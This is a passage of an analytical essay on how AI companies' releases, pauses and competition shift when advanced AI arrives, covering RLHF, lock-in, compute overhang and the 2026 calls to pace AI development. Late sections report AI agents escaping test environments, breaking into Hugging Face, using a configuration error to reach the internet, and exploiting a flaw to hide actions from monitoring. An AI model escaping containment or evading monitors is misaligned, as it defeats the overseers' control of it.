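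The commenter thought the months gained on a product were a lower bound on how far advanced AI had been brought forward, because AI tools speed up AI research and early money pays for more chips. Karnofsky answered that nearly all of these things would happen at some point anyway, and that bringing each of them forward by three months brings the end result forward by three months. That seems right if the release changes only dates, but it can fail if the release changes who takes part. Suppose a release that came one month early persuades a large company to enter the race five years sooner, and the company's presence makes the whole field 2 per cent faster. Over those five years the field gains more than five weeks, which is longer than the one month gained on the release.

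The effect could also be smaller than the simple calculation suggests, or even negative, because an early release alerts governments as well as investors. Karnofsky pointed out that how long people have been paying attention may matter more for regulation than for research. He also thought the harm from adding another careful AI company had fallen since mid-2022, because ChatGPT had already caused much of the acceleration he had feared.

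### The exchange over human feedback

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) prompted a more detailed argument about acceleration early that year. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a first step towards making AI systems do what people want. Critics said that RLHF had mainly made AI more useful and more profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems.

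Christiano replied that the method had made little difference to revenue so far, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that as the method became more important, it also became more certain that somebody would have used it anyway. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is a little over three days.

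He also argued that holding the method back would have created an "overhang". People would have underestimated AI systems for longer, then realised their mistake and abruptly increased spending, which would have undone part of any delay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT's effect on AI research was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano objected that many other things had also affected investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the surprising success of the transformer. If each were given so large a share of the credit, the shares would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

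Habryka then explained his figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, and thought it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation to products, which gave 50 to 125 billion, so ChatGPT's 10 billion was between 8 and 20 per cent of it. Christiano accepted this much more readily, and added a point in Habryka's favour. The squares of independent effects add, so a hundred independent events that each move investment by 10 billion produce a typical variation of only 100 billion, not 1,000 billion.

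On these figures, ChatGPT had raised AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that such a rise might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

A simple model gives similar numbers. If spending on AI doubles every year, permanently raising it by 2 per cent brings forward every later level of spending by about a week and a half, the time spending takes to grow by 2 per cent. A 5 per cent rise brings it forward by a little over three and a half weeks. The gain in research is probably smaller, because experience and ideas don't arrive faster in proportion to spending.

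Habryka's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go to general-purpose AI much more directly than most AI investment did, and so should count for three to five times as much. In the same model, a multiplier of four raises 2 to 5 per cent to 8 to 20 per cent, and the gain to roughly 6 to 14 weeks. The two men's estimates therefore differ mainly because of this multiplier, which Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between Google and Microsoft much fiercer.

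Total investment was also uncertain. Another commenter calculated that, at 900,000 dollars per employee including equipment, a company investing 50 billion dollars a year would need about 55,000 more people, when the largest companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 each. He guessed that the main companies would invest about 50 billion between them. If Habryka's 100 billion for start-ups is added, ChatGPT's 10 billion would be nearly 7 per cent of the total.

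They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that no other company focused on making AI more capable had set it up, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI.

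There was some evidence about how much RLHF itself had improved the product. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on answers that reviewers had rated highly and the other with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. But the second model may also have had better data, and some would say that both used RLHF, since both had learned from people's ratings. Habryka cited the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, and considered it too erratic for commercial use. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

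Someone also suggested to Christiano that his work could have made no difference, good or bad, if others would have developed the method anyway. He answered, "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and said he thought speeding things up was the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

All these figures are guesses, and Christiano called his own "wild". They also measure different things, since one concerns a researcher's work, another a product and a third a whole company. Drago made a much larger claim in 2025, writing that choices such as publishing the transformer, funding OpenAI as a non-profit and releasing ChatGPT had brought general intelligence "decades closer". His evidence is that experts' forecasts of the time remaining had shrunk tenfold since 2020. But forecasts can also shorten because forecasters learn that the technology was already nearer than they had thought,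 even if nothing has sped it up. Drago's claim also covers several choices together. Each may have made up for the absence of the others, so the delay without any of them could be far longer than the sum of the delays from removing each one alone.

### How quickly rivals catch up

By 2026 there were better measurements of a related matter, how far apart the leading developers are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of language models' abilities. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

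Scores from the first half of 2026 show how many developers were close together:

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | No |
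| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Yes |

Epoch AI gives a margin of error of several points for each score, so the order of the first two means little. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150, so the best score was rising by about 16 points a year. GLM-5.2 is an open model, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by the same seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

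Short leads suggest that no single company is now essential to further progress in AI. If the leader shut down, a rival would probably reach the same level within weeks or months, and others would soon follow. In 2023 it was still reasonable to say that OpenAI had hardly any competitors. In early September 2026, a separate index run by Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third.

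The seven-week figure is a poor guide to how long a company stays ahead, because the model that overtakes a company's best one can be its own. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Release dates can also hide a lead, since a company may finish training a model long before anyone else can use it.

Short leads also can't show what the field would look like if one of these companies had never existed. Suppose company B has spent four years following two months behind company A. If B would have worked just as fast alone, A's existence has brought the technology forward by two months. But B may have worked faster because it could read A's papers, hire A's staff and show investors A's profits, much as Soviet scientists built their bomb sooner because they had the American design. If B would otherwise have needed five years for the same progress, A's existence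 has brought the technology forward by a year and two months, even though the measured lead is still two months.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures, removing Anthropic in 2026 would probably cause only a short delay. But the figures don't measure how much Anthropic's presence sped up OpenAI's product releases or raised Google's spending, so they don't settle the argument between Karnofsky and the commenter.

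### "The future of AI is already written"

If a new technology depends little on any one company, it may not depend on anybody's choices. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to this conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the bottom.

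Barnett and colleagues argue that the order of inventions is largely fixed because technologies build on one another. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before people had learned to grind lenses. Drago replies that people who have reached the same level of technology can still choose what to build next, and that nobody needs bigger arrows to build a bigger shield. He is right that this dependence leaves much of the order open, though it rules out some sequences.

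Barnett and colleagues next argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible. They cite independent inventors, such as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They add that, judging by the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. This is good evidence that nobody could have trained GPT-4 much before 2020, but it doesn't show how late GPT-4 might have come without OpenAI. Some inventions come long after they become possible. For example, ether was available for three centuries before a surgeon operated with it.

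A further premise is that isolated societies arrive at the same solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs also had irrigation, cities on a grid, a bureaucracy and a professional army. Drago answers that the peoples of the region put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He rejects the explanation that they lacked animals to pull carts, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. It is doubtful that a llama cart would have been worth building in the Andes, but the wheeled toys show that a society can know of a technique for centuries without adopting it.

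Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies. They say restraint works when a technology has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or when its advantage is slow to arrive, as with human cloning, but that a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage will spread anyway, as nuclear weapons did. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs abroad.

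Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because one can always say afterwards that a technology people gave up was not decisive. The charge is partly fair, since the essay doesn't say how large or how quick an advantage has to be. But one can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes, so the claim could in principle fail a test. The British export ban also shows that restrictions can cause delays, sometimes very long ones. A commenter on LessWrong noted that China kept the secret of making silk from spreading west for several centuries, although it was worth a fortune.

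Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which helps them in nearly every job. They give the example of a cleaner, who can clean only one room at a time even with a better vacuum, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago replies that tools for workers could improve faster because they would have more customers, and each customer's experience would help the makers improve them. He admits that such tools may not stay competitive at every task and that he can't guarantee his approach will work. He also has a commercial interest in this approach, since his company is building AI systems that serve individual users.

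The essay by Barnett and colleagues makes a claim about dates and a claim about form, and the evidence for them differs. On dates, they hold that people can hasten or delay full automation but not prevent it. This is compatible with a speed-up of any size, and they give no estimate. Someone can also consistently believe that full automation is bound to come and still work to bring it sooner, which answers Drago's objection that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it.

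On the form technology takes, the essay claims that much the same technologies will appear in much the same sequence whatever people choose now, and that people will develop them "in roughly the same way". Independent inventions support this only when one describes the technology very broadly. The robot argument makes it fairly likely that machines will do most paid work at some time, but it doesn't show whether a few companies will own those machines or each person will have one that acts for them. The essay's example of the telephone doesn't help answer that, since American courts did a great deal to decide who controlled it.

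Jan Kulveit, who studies how people might gradually lose power to AI, raised a broader objection. He granted that humanity does not currently act as one coordinated agent, but thought that it could become one and then choose among technologies. A commenter replied that this might take 100 or 500 years, whereas the problem would arrive in 10 to 50. Kulveit also recalled that in 2023 Barnett had described how AI might gradually take over, and had thought that people could perhaps prevent this by using AI to see it coming. Barnett answered that his views had changed less than Kulveit implied. He wants to speed up AI because he expects it to produce medical advances that could save billions of lives, and he doubts that a pause would make a violent AI takeover much less likely.

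Some readers accepted that the technology was coming but still rejected the conclusion. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, largely shares the view that technology shapes societies, but compares the technology's arrival to the end of British rule. Keller thinks America, Canada and India were all going to become independent, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Another commenter under Kulveit's reply argued that what advanced AI leads to depends on how people build it, which plausibly depends on when, because people who build it later will know more about how to do it well. If so, a choice that seems to change only the date of advanced AI can also change its form.

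## Whether one or two years could be decisive for advanced AI

People who work on AI sometimes defend themselves by saying that advanced AI was coming anyway, so their work changed only the date. Some critics reply that with this technology a change of one or two years could decide the outcome. Their reply rests on five premises, though they seldom state all of them:

1. AI companies' choices change the date at which advanced AI arrives.
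2. Some arrangements that people make around that date, such as who controls the systems and what the systems are for, may last a very long time.
3. People will settle those arrangements within a short window.
4. The world would differ in relevant ways if advanced AI arrived a year or two later.
5. Those differences would help to decide which arrangements last.

If all five hold, someone who brings advanced AI forward has changed the outcome as well as the timing. If each of the last four is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. An opponent can fairly call the argument shaky, but a supporter can fairly reply that a roughly one in four chance of changing how the world is run for generations is reason enough for care.

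Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic are the main proponents of the claim that companies change when advanced AI arrives. Estimates of this effect for a single product or company mostly range from days to months. William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that arrangements made around advanced AI could last. Fearing a short window, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if slowing down "bought us even an extra year or two", and developers used it to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

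Some opponents of slowing down rely on much the same premises. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That makes sense only if arriving first, perhaps by a few months, has lasting consequences.

### Whether the arrangements would last

Institutions usually change because the people who run them die, their successors have different aims, and people forget what the founders meant. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove each of these causes. Computers can store a detailed account of an institution's aims and correct copying errors indefinitely. AI systems that serve those aims don't age, and many identical copies can check one another for drift. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military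 powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

That is a claim about what would be possible. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill goes further, arguing that there is a real chance of something like it this century. He is responding to the view that the effects of anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, will fade. Besides institutions run by AI, he points to rulers who might live indefinitely and people who could choose the character of their successors.

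Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how unrelated events may erase the effects of a choice. If the chance of such an event is 1 per cent a year, the effects last 100 years on average. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that competition may keep pushing the world in directions that hardly anyone would have chosen, in which case nobody could lock in an outcome.

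The argument that one or two years could be decisive can still hold despite most of this, because it only requires early arrangements to last for decades, not millions of years. History shows that the form of a technology can last that long. Light-water reactors and the QWERTY keyboard both outlasted the circumstances in which people chose them. Exclusive control has been shorter. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, and Bell's main telephone patent expired after seventeen. AI might be different, since a government or company with capable AI could perhaps use it to stop rivals from catching up, which neither telephones nor a handful of atomic bombs allowed. We can't test that possibility against the historical record. The record is a better guide to questions of design, such as whether an AI agent answers to its user or to the company that runs it, where it suggests that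 early choices could easily last a generation.

### How short the window is

The case for a short window rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's researchers thought this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Progress might then become so fast that people would have to make decades' worth of decisions within a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

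By September 2026 Amodei thought that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his own company's speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He does think AI could help find improvements in training as early as 2027. The two men run research at different companies, so both may be right. But if Pachocki's account holds for the whole field, faster progress in 2026 is weak evidence that a self-reinforcing loop has begun.

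There may also be no single window, because armies, courts, schools and employers could each settle how they use AI at a different time over several decades. A shift of one year would then matter to only a few of them. A catastrophe, however, would settle the outcome for all of them at once. The case for a short window is therefore strongest for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and weaker for questions such as how people share the wealth AI produces.

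### What would be different a year or two later

Changing when a technology arrives alters the outcome only if the timing of something relevant does not change with it, as the timing of the drought did not depend on when the seawater machine arrived. For AI, the timing of most relevant factors would partly shift with the technology's arrival.

| | What sets its date | If advanced AI came two years later |
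|---|---|---|
| American elections | The constitution | Other people might be in office |
| Laws on AI | Legislatures' calendars, and incidents involving AI | More laws, unless the incidents came later too |
| Chip production | Factory building, and demand from AI companies | Probably more chips |
| Safety research that needs no new models | Funding and the number of researchers | About two more years of it |
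| Safety research on the newest models | When those models exist | More only if the delay comes after they exist |
| Chinese developers | Their supply of chips, and access to American models | Closer behind, or no closer |

The clearest way a year could matter is by changing who is in office when advanced AI arrives. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and the constitution does not allow Trump a third term. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in the middle of 2028, a one-year delay would put a different president in charge of the government's response. If, as of January 2026, advanced AI was equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a one-year delay would have a one in ten chance of moving its arrival past the inauguration. Congress changes more often, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,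 reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were building.

Legislation is harder to classify. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If this is right, extra calendar time helps legislators more than it helps anyone else. But legislators also react to what AI does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the alarm that followed considerably strengthened calls to slow AI development. If agents had become capable of that two years later, much of the political response would probably have come two years later too.

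Chinese companies' progress may also depend on how fast American companies advance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil (use as teachers for their own) and worse algorithms to steal. The average gap of seven months between American and Chinese companies fits this account, but it could also arise if both were advancing independently at the same speed.

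### Unused computing power

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a reason for preferring that advanced AI come sooner. He argued that an early arrival would probably mean a slower transition because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. Chip makers produce more and better chips every year, so if AI research stood still for a while, researchers could afterwards train much larger models almost at once. People would then have less time to adapt than if AI had improved step by step.

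Suppose AI improves by ten points a year, five from more computing power and five from better methods. If developers stop for a year while chip makers carry on, the developers can quickly recover the five points that come from chips when they resume. The halt has then delayed AI by only six months, and five points of progress have come in a short time. If all progress came from chips, the halt would not have delayed AI at all.

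The weak point is the assumption that chip makers would keep up production even if AI products were delayed. AI companies buy chips because AI products sell, so releasing a product early also increases the stock of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip production, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a small overhang. A government that imposed a halt could also limit how quickly developers scaled up afterwards. Even so, some catching up after any pause seems likely. Anthropic put off training its next model in late 2026, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

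### The gap between language models and advanced AI

Also in 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in a forum post that OpenAI had reduced the risk from AI, mainly by releasing useful but fallible products that let the public discuss the dangers in concrete terms. One commenter relayed the objection that some product would have alarmed the public sooner or later, perhaps when advanced AI was just as far off. On this view, OpenAI deserves little credit for the alarm, but does deserve blame for a race that might not otherwise have started.

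Another commenter described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, advanced AI arrives once computing power is cheap enough, whatever anyone does, so an early chatbot only gives people more time to study such systems. In the other, progress depends on a series of insights, and reaching one early makes the rest come sooner. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second, and guessed that without OpenAI something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later.

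A third commenter doubted that those years would have helped much, because earlier work on controlling AI had often assumed systems quite unlike language models, and most of it would have produced nothing useful. On this view, the years that matter are those between the arrival of language models, which researchers can learn from, and the arrival of advanced AI. The dates in the table are invented.

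| Effect of OpenAI's early work | Language models | Advanced AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2026 | 2036 | 10 |
| Only language models come earlier | 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| Both come equally early | 2022 | 2032 | 10 |
| Advanced AI moves by more | 2022 | 2030 | 8 |

The commenter who had described the two worlds guessed that language models and advanced AI had moved by about the same amount, since language models are useful enough to drive the work that leads to advanced AI. But if a chatbot had been released in 2026, chips would have been cheaper, so later progress might have been faster and the gap shorter. On the other hand, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and its rapid releases may have intensified the race more than another company would have, so the gap might have been longer without them. Even if the gap is unchanged, only research that depends on language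 models keeps the same amount of time. Elections and treaty negotiations follow the calendar, so in the last two rows politicians have four or six fewer years before advanced AI arrives.

### Early years and late months

Amodei says the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" because there was little to do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models as an enormous source of insight.

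A month of work near the critical period is worth more than a year well before it if people learn more than twelve times as fast near the critical period. That is conceivable for safety research, because researchers could study the relevant systems directly and use AI to help. It is much less plausible for work that is slow even when urgent, such as training a generation of safety researchers or negotiating and verifying a treaty. Nobody can do these in a month, so early years matter most for them.

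People also cannot save early years for later use. A company that is ahead can pause until its rivals catch up, which is one argument for wanting careful companies to lead, but this gives it very little time. Lotz reported that in November Amodei called six weeks a very large delay, since the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A year-long pause in the critical period would require an agreement or a law.

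Nick Bostrom comes to a similar view by starting from the harm done by delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and success would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Developing superintelligence is then better than never developing it unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 per cent.

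Few people propose never building it, however, and comparing building it now with building it next year gives a quite different result. Roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, then by the same simple calculation a year's wait is worthwhile for the average person if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For an eighty-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to fall by nearly 5 points. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the delay is worthwhile even for the eighty-year-old. A tenth year of delay, when researchers have solved the easier problems, might well not be worthwhile for either.

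Bostrom's fuller models also account for progress in safety and the quality of people's lives. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Someone who also gives weight to future generations, as Bostrom did in his 2003 essay, will accept far longer delays.

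### The calls to slow down in 2026

In an essay that Semafor summarised in January, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, and that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, according to Fortune, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

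The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July did not ask for a pause either. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, because society might need "the option to buy time" and no company or country would slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

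Amodei's September essay was unusual in giving a time frame. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers stay below a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later Amodei published principles for legislation, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

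Alberto writes that Trump refused to slow down and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

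Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the argument about authoritarian states weak, since he thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow precautions. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined.

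### Weeks of pause and years of delay

Both leading companies paused or postponed some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models on their way to release. In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January.

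| Pause | Length | Share of one year | Share of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 4 per cent | 2 per cent |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 3 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 6 weeks | 12 per cent | 6 per cent |

Even these small shares probably overstate the effect on the date of advanced AI. Each company paused while its rivals carried on, and each continued some of its research. A six-week delay at one company delays the whole field by six weeks only if nobody else could have taken its place.

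Outsiders also cannot easily check the Anthropic delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start, and that new Claude models reached customers in September and November. Anthropic told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some change to the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

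Recurring waiting periods could add up to more. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei would like a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining a year would take 26 of the 14-day waits or four to six of the longer ones. The real gain would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Among the measures taken or proposed in 2026 that have a definite length, only the 60-to-90-day wait comes near the year or two that Amodei asked for, and it depends on Congress.

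### Who would use the extra time

OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September is a fairly well-documented example of how a developer uses extra time. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed what it had found and told the makers of the software. It could hardly have done this in 2023, when no agent was skilled enough to find such flaws, which supports the view that extra time is worth more late in AI development than early.

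Outside evaluators had less information. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, that more than 100 other employees are due to follow, and that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Some of this work protects the company's model from theft, which serves its commercial interests as well as the public's.

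These examples concern the safety of particular systems, where more time very probably helps. It is much less clear that more time would improve the arrangements for who controls AI. Amodei hopes it would allow public deliberation, but lobbyists, governments that want AI for surveillance and companies trying to entrench themselves could use the time too. Whether 2030 would be a better year than 2028 for settling these questions depends on who is in office and which companies are ahead, and nobody in 2026 can know that.

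Mowshowitz doubts that companies will put their own safeguards under real scrutiny. He thinks that outside evaluators have not had the full access that employees have, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property, and that a company could meet a legal duty to assess its risks without revealing much. If he is right, a law that only made companies wait would not ensure that anyone used the extra time. Pachocki tries to address this by proposing that developers agree in advance on what they must demonstrate before they go past the ceiling.
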